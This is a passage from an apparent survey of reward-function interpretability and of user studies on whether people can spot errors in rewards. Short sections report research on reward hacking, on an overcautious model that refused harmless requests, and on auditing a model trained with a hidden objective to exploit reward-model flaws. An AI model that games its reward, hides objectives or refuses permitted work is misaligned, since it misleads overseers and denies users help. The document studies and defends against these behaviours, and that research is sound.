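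In 2020, Michaud, Gleave and Russell applied both techniques to learned rewards in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They knew of no earlier work that had done so with neural networks. Their first environment was an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The agent earned 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise. The reward network received one image from before each move and one from after. It was trained on the true rewards, which are cleaner than human labels.

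The true rule finds the goal in the first image and checks whether the agent covers it in the second. The saliency map showed that the network relied almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned a shortcut. An agent standing on the goal hides it, so the network could give 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 when one was. They tested this with *counterfactual inputs*, which are images made by hand to show situations that might never occur in the game.

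| Altered image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, agent covers one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks | 1 | Negative |

The map suggested the hypothesis, and the altered images confirmed it. Maps are vague but quick to make, so it is reasonable to use them to find a hypothesis and then take the extra time to make altered images, which can settle a specific question.

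In the video game Seaquest, the occlusion map showed that the reward network relied on the score display. The score changes at the same time as the reward, so the network could predict the reward without learning how the game works. In Breakout, the score changes one step after the reward, and the network relied on the ball instead.

When the researchers removed the score from the Seaquest screen, the learned reward became very noisy. A policy trained on it still earned 540 points, against 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the two policies earned 712 and 1,746. Removing the feature the learned reward had relied on most therefore did not make it perform worse relative to the true reward.

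The researchers attribute this to saliency methods treating every change in output as equally important, even one that cannot affect the best policy. Swapping the rewards of the two best states may change the output only slightly but alter the policy a great deal. They also warn that their methods could give "a false sense of security", because they can reveal faults but aren't guaranteed to find them. The researchers interpreted the maps themselves and knew the true rewards, so these experiments don't show how well other readers would interpret them.

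### Contrasting trajectories and responses

A hand-made image may show a state no agent could reach, and it can't explain behaviour that takes several steps. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, pair part of a trajectory with an alternative that starts in the same state, and show the average reward of each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives an average of 4 and a car that swerves receives 2. A viewer might conclude that the reward function penalises swerving, but it could equally be penalising getting close to the next lane, and it would take another pair to tell which.

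Their program searches for informative pairs using a weighted sum of six criteria. The two members of a good pair differ greatly in reward but are otherwise similar. They are short and start where the choice of action matters. The alternative should be something an agent trained on this reward might plausibly do, and the pair should differ from those the viewer has already seen. One version of the search builds the alternative action by action, simulating many continuations. Another departs from the original for a few steps and then follows the trained policy.

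Wehner and colleagues tried this in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues seven people and fights the fire. They learned a reward from 1,000 demonstrations and generated one pair for each of 1,000 further trajectories. They then trained a second neural network on such pairs to predict the rewards of trajectories it hadn't seen. Training on the pairs brought its predictions closer to the learned reward, though they were still imperfect. This is a proper prediction test, but it used a neural network in place of a human reader, who would probably lose patience after a few dozen of the hundreds of pairs a network can learn from.

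The same idea works for language. A researcher can give the reward model two responses that differ in one respect, such as length or confidence, and compare the scores. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for analysing reward models, includes probes of this kind. Of the two reward models Nadaf examined, Skywork scored the more confident responses lower, while ArmoRM, the 19-attribute model from the previous section, scored them higher. But he used only two pairs of responses for this comparison and treats the result as a rough indication.

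### Scoring every possible one-word answer

People who choose examples by hand mostly find the faults they thought to look for. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* by testing every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or a fragment of text). They had ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama 3 each scored about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma about 256,000.

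Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The one built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and gave most of its lowest scores to fragments of code. It also gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in the part of its ranking the researchers show.

Across their analyses, Christian and colleagues found that reward models systematically undervalued references to groups including gay people, Black people and Jews. As an outside standard, they used about 1.8 million comparisons between people, things and concepts, made by 12,515 people on a website. They suspect that words for minority groups had appeared disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses used for training, which would be a case of causal confusion.

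They also found a preference for common words. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain this, so they controlled for each word's emotional tone using lists compiled by human experts. The preference remained significant in five of the ten models when asked for the "greatest thing", and in eight when asked for the worst thing. The researchers think it may come from the underlying language models, which learned to predict common words before they were trained to judge responses.

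Many tokens scored badly on both the question about the best thing and the question about the worst, and a few, including "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. The ranking for the worst thing was therefore not simply the reverse of the ranking for the best. A developer who reads only the top of one list could misunderstand what the reward model treats as good.

The method needs no approximation because it ranks answers by the reward model's actual scores. It is uncertain what these rankings imply about ordinary responses, because reward models are trained mainly on full answers and a single word is an unusual input. Exhaustive search also quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer, since 128,000 tokens give about 16 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation program that looks for extreme scores without trying every answer,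 and they report similar biases.

### The reward as a direction inside the network

A search over inputs shows which responses score well but not how the network arrives at the scores. The easiest part to examine is the last step, the weighted sum of the network's internal activity. With h for the activity in the final layer, w for the weights and b for a constant, the reward is

r = w · h + b

The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations, and a response scores higher the farther its activation h lies along that direction. In the usual architecture, each layer adds something to h, so multiplying each addition by w splits the reward exactly into contributions from the parts of the network. This is called *attribution*. It might show that layer 31 contributed 5.6 points, but that precise figure would mean little to a nurse.

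A *sparse autoencoder* can give the contributions more meaningful units. It is a second network, trained to rebuild h from a large dictionary of features of which only a few are active at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its direction. Substituting this into the reward formula gives each feature a fixed weight, w · dᵢ.

Suppose that h has just two numbers, w is (2, −1) and all constants are zero. A chatbot's answer about heating an elderly person's bedroom has h = (2.7, 0.9), so its reward is 2 × 2.7 − 0.9 = 4.5. A small autoencoder with three features describes the answer as follows:

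| Feature, with its label | Direction | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific temperature | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Advises seeing a doctor | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Mentions the person's age | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | | 4.4 |

This gives the reader a short explanation of the score and a reason for concern, because the reward model would lower a response's score for advising someone to see a doctor. The missing 0.1 comes from the part of h that the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

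The weights in this table are calculated, but each label is a guess, usually made by a language model, about what the texts that activate a feature have in common. If the first feature actually responds to any number, including a wrong one, its contribution of 4.0 is still correct, but the reader will misunderstand it.

### When attribution and causes disagree

Even an exact division of the score among a network's parts may not show what would happen if one part changed. Suppose a late layer adds 3 points directly, but another layer would add the same 3 points if the first were removed. Attribution assigns 3 points to the late layer, yet removing it leaves the score unchanged. An early layer might add nothing directly, and so be assigned 0 points, while providing information that both later layers need. Removing it would lower the score by 3 points.

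Nadaf checked for this with *activation patching*. His program replaces the activity of one part of the network with that part's activity on a different response, then runs the rest of the network again and measures the change in reward. He compared the results with attribution for 64 parts of each reward model, two in each of 32 layers. For a pair of responses that tested Skywork on helpfulness, the two methods picked out completely different parts:

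| Rank | Largest by attribution | Largest by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 31 (5.60) | Layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | Layer 30 (1.90) | Layer 1 (11.53) |
| 3 | Layer 29 (0.91) | Layer 0, attention part (6.09) |

The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, where 1 would mean that the methods ordered the parts identically. If a developer tried to remove a bias by editing the layers with the largest attributions, the edit might have hardly any effect.

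The size of the gap is uncertain because these averages come from one pair of responses in each of three categories. Nadaf ran the attributions alone on about 695 pairs per reward model and found the last layer dominant almost every time. Patching is also an imperfect standard, since swapping activity between responses can put the network into a state that no real text would produce. The experiment still shows that attribution can be badly wrong about causes, which is Nadaf's main conclusion. The evidence is numerical and involved no human readers.

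Some of his other measurements are hard to reconcile. He extracted directions for six concepts from contrasting responses and added each direction to Skywork's internal activity. "Confidence" and "hedging" both raised the reward, although they are near opposites in ordinary language. "Agreement" raised it most, yet Skywork strongly penalised sycophantic responses in the paired probes. The sycophancy result comes from only two pairs, so that probe could be misleading, or the "agreement" direction could represent something other than agreement.

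The library can also perform the autoencoder decomposition described above, but Nadaf lists running it on these reward models as future work.

### Building the autoencoder into the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, remove the reconstruction error by making the features part of the reward model. They call the result SARM. They first train an autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a language model, using the last token of each passage so that the features reflect the passage as a whole. They then discard the layers above and attach a weight to each feature:

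r = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …

SARM's reward is exactly a weighted sum of the autoencoder's feature activations. Training on preference labels adjusts the feature weights and the layers below the autoencoder, while the autoencoder itself stays fixed. Unlike ArmoRM, SARM needs no ratings on named attributes, because GPT-4o names the features afterwards from the texts that activate them.

Most of the printed examples have weights with sensible signs. A feature labelled as calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one labelled as harmful actions and advice has −0.00088. The labels are less reliable. One positive feature is labelled "Ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include a stock closing line that invites the user to ask further questions. If the feature partly responds to polite endings, the reward model gives them higher scores, and a reader couldn't tell this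 from the label. Zhang and colleagues don't report having people check the labels.

Size is also a problem. The dictionary for the 8-billion-parameter base model has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which can be active for one response. A reader can look at the largest few contributions to a score but could hardly review the whole objective.

Zhang and colleagues ran one intervention test, in which they multiplied the weight of the feature most closely associated with safe responses by a constant. Scores rose for good responses to safety-related prompts and barely changed for other responses, including bad responses to the same prompts. Changing a weight can only affect responses in which that feature is active, so the result shows that the feature was active mainly in good responses to safety-related prompts. The researchers did not train a language model with the altered reward.

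The readable form did not reduce accuracy on RewardBench 2, an updated version of RewardBench. The largest SARM scored 73.6, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model almost twice its size and 66.5 for ArmoRM. When the researchers replaced the trained autoencoder with random starting values, the score fell to 68.4. The features learned beforehand therefore helped the model judge responses, though this does not show that a person can understand them.

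### Explaining the preference labels

Some faults are already present in the labels, so a developer can look for them before training a reward model. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that reverses the usual use of a constitution by starting with preference labels and deriving plain-language principles that could explain them. AI annotators evaluate these principles, and a person can then read them to look for biases.

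Suppose people have chosen between the answers in each of 100 pairs about heating. An AI annotator agrees with the human choice in 80 pairs when told to choose the answer with a specific temperature, and in 78 when told to choose the longer answer. Both principles summarise the labels well, but if specific answers are usually longer, we can't tell from the labels which principle people had in mind.

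This kind of agreement measures how well a language model can predict the labels from a principle. It can show that the principle fits the labels, but not that anyone chose for that reason. Gaebler and colleagues group this method with *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), in which Movva, Milli and colleagues learn interpretable descriptions of preference data. A developer who finds an unwanted preference this way could relabel the affected pairs or collect new ones before training.

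The feeding task of Tien and colleagues showed that an accurate description of the labels is not a description of the reward model. *From Weights to Words* (2026) addresses the related problem of expressing what a preference model has inferred in natural language and letting people edit it.

### Inferring the reward from a trained model's responses

An outside auditor may have neither the labels nor the reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward by comparing a language model's responses before and after it was trained on human feedback. They aim to find *reward hacking*, in which a model earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward.

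They assume that training made each response more or less likely according to its reward. With suitable units, this gives

reward = log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant for the prompt

Suppose training raises the probability of a refusal from 1% to 8% and lowers that of a direct answer from 20% to 10%. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probability are 2.08 and −0.69, so the inferred reward is 2.77 higher for refusing than for answering directly, which is a bad sign if the question was harmless.

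The method doesn't need to calculate these probabilities. For each prompt, it takes one response from the trained model and four from the earlier version, and trains a new reward network to pick out the first:

P(correct choice) = exp(R₀) / [exp(R₀) + exp(R₁) + … + exp(R₄)]

If the network gives the trained model's response a reward of 2 and the others 0, this probability is 7.39/11.39, or about 0.65. Beigi and colleagues then use a sparse autoencoder to split the inferred reward into features, as in the bedroom example.

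To find the features responsible for hacking, the researchers need about 100 to 500 examples of each kind of hacking. They compare each feature's average contribution on these examples with its usual contribution, and flag the feature if its contribution is positive and more than two standard deviations above normal. For example, a feature that normally contributes 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, is three standard deviations above normal if it contributes 0.9 on hacked responses.

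The researchers tested the method on language models trained with five known reward models, so they could compare the inferred reward with the true one. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, somewhat lower than the minimum of 0.89 given in the paper's introduction. ArmoRM, whose weights change with the prompt, was the hardest to recover. The researchers also trained new language models on the inferred rewards. GPT-4 preferred the new models' responses to the original models' 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

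In a test of length bias, the method flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups: elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions, and Beigi and colleagues report no check by human judges. The method started from examples of length bias, though they present the groups as something it found without guidance on what to look for. Given one hacked response and one other, the total contribution of the flagged features would rank the hacked response higher 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length.

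The repairs provide stronger evidence that the features matter. In one experiment, a language model had become too cautious and refused 23.4% of harmless requests. The researchers subtracted the flagged features from the inferred reward and continued training. Refusals of harmless requests fell to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%. Unlike the tests of SARM and reward-lens, this experiment measured how an intervention changed behaviour. The result supports the choice of features as a group but can't confirm the description of any single feature.

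Because the method works from behaviour, it may attribute to the reward a habit that the language model picked up in training for some other reason. This matters more to a developer who wants to repair the original reward model than to an auditor who wants to know what the language model now tends to do. Both need some idea of the fault already, because the method can't flag a kind of hacking without examples of it.

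## Whether reading a reward helps people find its errors

The case for inspectable objectives depends on readers recognising errors in the reward. Most user studies measure something easier, such as whether people understand the reward they were shown, but a person can fully understand a wrong reward and still approve it.

### Four ways to test a reader

The care home's heating reward gives 1 for each comfortable step and subtracts 0.6 for each step of heating. With four steps left, the best policy under this reward heats a room at 65°F but not one at 63°F. A study could test how well a nurse understands the reward in four ways.

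| Outcome | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| Recall | States the two terms and their weights |
| Prediction | Works out that the 63°F room will stay cold |
| Choice | Sees one version with a charge of 0.6 and one with 0.4, and picks the better |
| Detection | Sees only the first version, with no hint of a fault, and objects to it |

Choosing between two versions of a reward is easier than detecting an error in one, because seeing both draws the reader's attention to the heating charge, and she would be right half the time by guessing. She can also choose the better version when neither is good. A developer who has just learned one reward from data, and doesn't know whether it is sound, needs to be able to detect errors.

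A developer who can't read the reward would normally train an agent and watch some rollouts, so reading is useful if it reveals errors that rollouts miss, or the same errors sooner or with less effort. Few studies compare the two methods.

### Recall and prediction

Sanneman and Shah proposed four tests of whether a person understands a robot's reward. In the two recall tests, people either describe in their own words what the robot is rewarded for, or pick the relevant features from a list that includes decoys and weight them. In the two prediction tests, people either choose the trajectory with the highest reward or demonstrate the best behaviour themselves.

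The recall score is the number of features and rankings that the person's answer shares with the truth, divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a delivery robot's reward depends on time, noise and spills, in that order of importance. The correct answer then has three features and three pairwise rankings. Someone who names time, noise and battery use, and ranks time above noise, gives four items, three of them correct. The two lists contain seven distinct items, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. For demonstrations, the score is the share of the best possible return that the person achieves. If the best trajectory has a return of 10 and the person's has a return of 8, the score is 0.8.

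All four tests score people on how well their answers match the robot's own reward. If the nurse demonstrated warming the 63°F room, she would lose marks even though she would be right about what the resident needs. High scores therefore show that an explanation conveys the robot's reward, but they don't measure whether people notice when that reward is wrong.

Sanneman and Shah planned to use these tests to compare six kinds of explanation. Three present the features: the whole reward, a subset of it, or a version that replaces raw features with broader concepts. The other three show behaviour: the best and worst trajectories, a summary of important moments, or decomposed values. Their follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), found that showing people the reward directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, although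 people worked harder and understood less as the number of features grew. This is encouraging for recall and prediction. The user studies of reward bars tested similar abilities by asking people to predict an agent's actions or describe its priorities.

### A reward made of four numbers

Hungry-Thirsty is a small grid world for which experts have repeatedly struggled to design a good reward. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves between squares. The agent can move, eat or drink, and its goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

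The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so four numbers define it. The table gives the task's measure of success and two rewards that participants wrote in a study by Booth, Knox and colleagues, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023).

| Agent's condition | Measure of success | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
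| Hungry only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under Participant 25's reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, even though both participants' rewards look sensible. Both participants assigned the highest number to the best condition and the lowest to the worst, and both gave some credit for quenching thirst, which the agent must do before it can eat.

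Participant 23's reward works when the food and water are close together and fails when they are far apart. Suppose the agent becomes thirsty ten steps after each drink, which is the average. If the food is three steps away, the agent walks there (3 × 0.5), eats seven times (7 × 1), walks back thirsty (3 × −0.05) and drinks (0.5). It earns 8.85 in 14 steps, or about 0.63 per step. If the food is nine steps away, it has time to eat only once before it becomes thirsty, and the round trip earns 5.55 in 20 steps, or about 0.28 per step. Staying at the water earns nearly 0.5 per step, so the agent goes to the food only when it is near.

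### Thirty experts and their own rewards

Booth and colleagues asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train the best Hungry-Thirsty agent they could in an hour. The participants chose the reward, the learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. The researchers then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the true measure of success as the best possible policy.

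83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% passed when the two were in opposite corners. The other 53% of participants had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task, although they knew exactly what the task was.

The researchers also recorded what participants said as they worked. In the sessions, 83% of the experts judged how good each condition was by itself, for instance by giving the best one 1 and the worst one −1. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time or that the agent might visit some conditions more often than others. Booth and colleagues identify this as the main cause of the faulty rewards. Participant 23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, yet still submitted a reward function that gave that condition a positive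 reward.

This study tested how well people write rewards, not how well they inspect them. But a person who submitted a faulty reward had also looked at it and missed the fault. Someone else's reward might be easier to criticise than one's own, and the participants were also tuning an algorithm. Still, they had advantages that most reviewers lack, since the reward was only four numbers, its terms were meaningful and success was clearly defined.

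Trial and error didn't keep participants from choosing bad rewards. The positions of the food and water changed each time a participant trained a new agent, so a bad reward could produce good results if the layouts happened to be easy. The choice of algorithm could also mislead participants. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that performed much better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Participant 20, for example, discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 over all of training with one of these algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with the same algorithm.

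In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did. Changing only the discount factor produced an almost unrelated ranking, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12. An agent can therefore do poorly because its reward doesn't suit the training set-up, and a person would be unlikely to spot this by reading the reward.

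### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

Experts might do better if they could see which behaviours a reward favours. Muslimani and colleagues designed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to summarise this in one number. A person ranks some trajectories, the reward ranks the same trajectories by their returns, and the coefficient measures the agreement between the two rankings:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

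P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the coefficient with a self-driving car. Driving safely has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and crashing −50. A fourth option drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this gamble above staying parked. Most people would rank staying parked above the gamble but agree with the rest of the ranking. The two rankings match on five of the six pairs of options and differ on one. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

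A reader who saw only the three returns would find nothing odd, since a crash is clearly the worst outcome. To notice the error, the reader has to think of the gamble and calculate its expected return. The crash's return would have to be below −90 for staying parked to have a higher expected return than the gamble.

The coefficient can also miss errors, because it covers only the trajectories the person ranked. If none of them involves a risk of crashing, a reward that tolerates crashes could score a perfect 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend ranking widely different behaviours. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores based on 12 varied trajectories correlated closely with scores based on 1,200.

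### Choosing the better of two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the coefficient helped 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. Participants first studied the rules of Hungry-Thirsty, passed a quiz and played the game. They received video clips of 12 trajectories and a ranking of them, supposedly from a domain expert. They then chose between two rewards at a time for training an agent to match the expert's preferences. Many of the rewards came from participants in Booth and colleagues' study.

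The researchers counted a choice as correct if the chosen reward produced better agents than the other, on average across three learning algorithms and many settings. Every participant worked under all three conditions.

| Information shown with the two rewards | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 65% |
| Alignment coefficient for each reward | 93% |
| Coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% |

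With only the rewards to read, 55% of participants did no better than chance. More time didn't solve the problem, as six people spent longer with the rewards alone than with the extra help and still made worse choices. Three participants made every choice correctly from the rewards alone, but one of them still called it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

This is the most direct evidence on choice, and it suggests that a short, clear reward is not enough for people to choose well. The figures of 93% and 95% don't show that people can inspect rewards well with a little help. The coefficient already measured how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking, so a participant could pick the higher number without reading either reward. The ranking was also ideal, since the researchers had generated it from the task's true measure of success. A real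 expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce.

Participants in the first condition also had the ranking and the clips, so they lacked only the coefficient itself, which they could in principle have calculated by hand. No group watched agents trained on the competing rewards, so we can't tell from this study whether people would have done better or worse than 65% with rollouts.

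### How much depends on which rollouts people watch

Watching an agent can also mislead people badly. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a grid with coloured balls and pools of lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, a program replaced the agent's policy with whichever policy in a prepared set best matched the corrections. The participants knew the scoring rule, which gave, for example, 4 points for a blue ball and −3 for lava. They had to judge whether the new policy was an improvement.

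The researchers randomly assigned people to different demonstrations. One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a board chosen to maximise the difference between the policies' scores. When the new policy was worse overall, the first group recognised this only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, while the second group recognised it 72.7% of the time. The first group had learned whether the agent improved in one familiar situation, and took improvement there as a sign of general improvement. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw.

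Solomon and colleagues' result makes "better than watching rollouts" an ambiguous claim, although they did not ask anyone to inspect a reward. An explanation could be much better than the first kind of demonstration and still worse than the second. The second kind is not always available, because the researchers used the true scoring rule to find the most revealing board, and a developer who is unsure of a reward has no such rule.

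### Telling people what a robot has not learned

Robots can also point out gaps in their own reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for robots that learn a reward as a weighted sum of features from demonstrations. Suppose a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug across a table. The mug stays upright in every demonstration, but its distance from a laptop varies a lot. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy keeping the mug level to think about it, and the robot can't tell which from the demonstrations alone.

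The method compares each feature's variation in the demonstrations with its variation in simulations where the demonstrator does or does not attend to it. It then generates a sentence naming the neglected feature, such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and prompts for new demonstrations.

In one study, twelve people gave demonstrations to a real robot arm. They knew that it should keep a mug upright, close to the table, and away from a laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, they either received no guidance, watched a rollout of what the robot had learned so far, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. The study is one of the few to compare an explanation directly with a rollout.

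The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations improved the learned reward, on a scale where 1 is the full range between the worst and best trajectories in the test set. The average change was +0.021 with the explanation, −0.016 with the rollout and −0.018 with no guidance. Much of the explanation's advantage came from the learning program, which treated demonstrations given after the explanation as mainly about the named feature and weighted them accordingly. Without that weighting, the average change with the explanation was −0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the explanation still gave the best result, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

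The difference was clearer in what people paid attention to. Nearly everyone reported concentrating on the right feature after the explanation, but people often picked the wrong one after the rollout. Even people who know all the objectives and have just watched the robot neglect one may not see which one it is.

A second experiment replaced the new demonstrations with comparisons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people each answered ten questions per task about which of two simulated trajectories was better. The experiment varied whether the program discarded its earlier inferences about the neglected feature and whether participants heard that feature's name. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Hearing the name also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the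 reported workload.

Directing people's attention so narrowly has a drawback. In simulations where the simulated person considered only the named feature, the reward improved quickly and then sometimes got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Both experiments tested whether people could correct a reward after being told what was wrong with it. The researchers made sure that the explanation always named the neglected feature, and that this feature was on a list everyone had seen. The results are good evidence that a precise warning helps people repair a reward, but they don't show that people would have noticed the neglected feature by reading the weights.

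### Finding a fault without being told where it is

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) came closer to testing detection in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*. They gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. Participants judged whether an agent following each specification would stay out of harm and complete its task in a capture-the-flag game. They were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve what they read, so they did better on valid specifications than on faulty ones, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

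A logical specification is harder to read than a short list of weights, so the 45% figure may not apply to simpler rewards. Reviewers' tendency to approve is more worrying, because a reviewer who accepts anything plausible will miss the errors that the review is supposed to catch.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, randomly assigned 70 people to two groups and showed them videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a simple game world. The researchers had caused each failure by removing, moving or blocking an object, and participants had to identify what had gone wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. One group had the video and four still images, while the other also had generated images of what the agent would have needed to see to act correctly.

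| Planted fault | Correct with video and stills | Correct with generated images added |
|---|---|---|
| Essential object moved | 33% | 86% |
| Essential object removed | 42% | 84% |
| Essential object blocked | 27% | 62% |
| Non-essential object removed | 3% | 27% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

The explanation more than doubled the success rate without taking participants any longer. But the faults were in the agent's surroundings, not in its reward. Unlike someone reviewing a learned reward, participants also knew that something was wrong and had only 16 answers to choose from. The last kind of fault is probably the most relevant to reward inspection, because the cause was not an obvious part of the task, and most participants missed it even with the explanation.

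Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) report the best-known test for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things that people would not want. Four teams then tried to find this hidden objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

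This suggests that auditors benefit from doing more than watching behaviour, but four teams are too few to show which kind of access helped. The training data also contained documents about the flaws that the model had learned to exploit, which gave the successful teams an unusually good clue. The teams were examining a trained model rather than a reward written in readable form.

The other examples of detection come from researchers checking their own work. For example, Bewley and Lecue found faults in reward trees, as did Kalra and Brown, and Gaebler and colleagues corrected a positive weight on sycophancy. These researchers knew the intended objective far better than an ordinary reviewer would.

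The table sorts the main studies by what they measured.

| Study | Outcome | Was reading compared with watching the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanneman and Shah, with follow-up | Recall and prediction | Yes, but for understanding only |
| User studies of reward bars | Prediction and describing priorities | Partly, since some control groups only watched |
| Booth and colleagues | Writing a reward | No |
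| Muslimani and colleagues | Choice between rewards | No |
| Solomon and colleagues | Choice between policies | No, everyone judged behaviour |
| Merker and colleagues, robot demonstrations | Correction of a named gap | Yes, with a spoken explanation instead of the reward |
| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | Correction of a named gap | No |
| Siu and colleagues | Detection in a logical specification | No |
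| Singh and colleagues | Detection of a planted fault in the surroundings | Video alone against video with explanation |
| Marks and colleagues | Detection of a hidden objective in a model | Not as a controlled comparison |

### What a direct test would compare

None of these studies planted errors in a reward function, assigned people at random to read the reward or watch rollouts, and counted the errors each group found. Singh and colleagues' design could be adapted to do this.

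The errors should be of several kinds, because reading a reward and watching rollouts probably reveal different ones. A missing track limit, as in Kalra and Brown's pole-balancing task, is invisible in rollouts that start near the centre of the track, but a reader might notice that the reward has no term for the track. With the coffee robot that waits at the desk until the last moment, each term of the reward looks reasonable, but a single rollout makes the problem obvious.

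A test of whether people can find errors in rewards should include some rewards that have none. Suppose it contains ten faulty rewards and ten sound ones. A reviewer who rejects all 20 catches every faulty reward but gives no help in telling them from the sound ones. A reviewer who rejects eight faulty rewards and two sound ones misses two faulty rewards but gives much better advice. Participants should not know how many faults to expect, because knowing would change how carefully they look.

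The study would need at least three groups: one that reads the reward, one that watches rollouts, and one that does both in the same total time. The rollouts should include unfamiliar starting positions, because Solomon and colleagues showed that people judge badly from familiar ones. The researchers should also record the time and computation used to train the agents, since one of the main arguments for reading a reward is that people can do it before any training. The readers should be people like the nurse, who know the task but have not seen the true reward.

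Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. If each person judged one faulty reward, and reading it raised the detection rate from 50% to 70%, researchers would need about 93 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Having each person judge several rewards would reduce that number.

Finally, participants should say what is wrong with a reward and propose a correction, and the researchers should train new agents on the corrected rewards. Rejecting a faulty reward for the wrong reason might still prevent harm but wouldn't help anyone fix the reward.

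### Why reading may still be worthwhile

Hungry-Thirsty is arguably a hard test for readable rewards. Muslimani and colleagues chose rewards that differed in scale or ranked conditions by their immediate appeal, so most of the candidates looked plausible. Anyone who understands the task is likely to question much cruder errors, such as a reward for driving away from the goal or for flattering the user. A few minutes of reading could prevent a wasted training run even if it caught only errors like these.

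Readers may also improve with training. The experts' most common mistake was to judge each condition separately and forget that rewards accumulate. A reviewer can learn to ask what the agent would earn per step if it repeated each available loop forever. In Participant 23's reward, the answer is 0.28 for fetching distant food and nearly 0.5 for staying at the water. The three practitioners who made perfect choices from the rewards alone show that some people can already reason this way in a small environment. But Participant 23 knew about the danger and submitted the faulty reward anyway, and Siu and colleagues found that familiarity with formal methods came with overconfidence, so a written checklist might be safer than relying on expertise.

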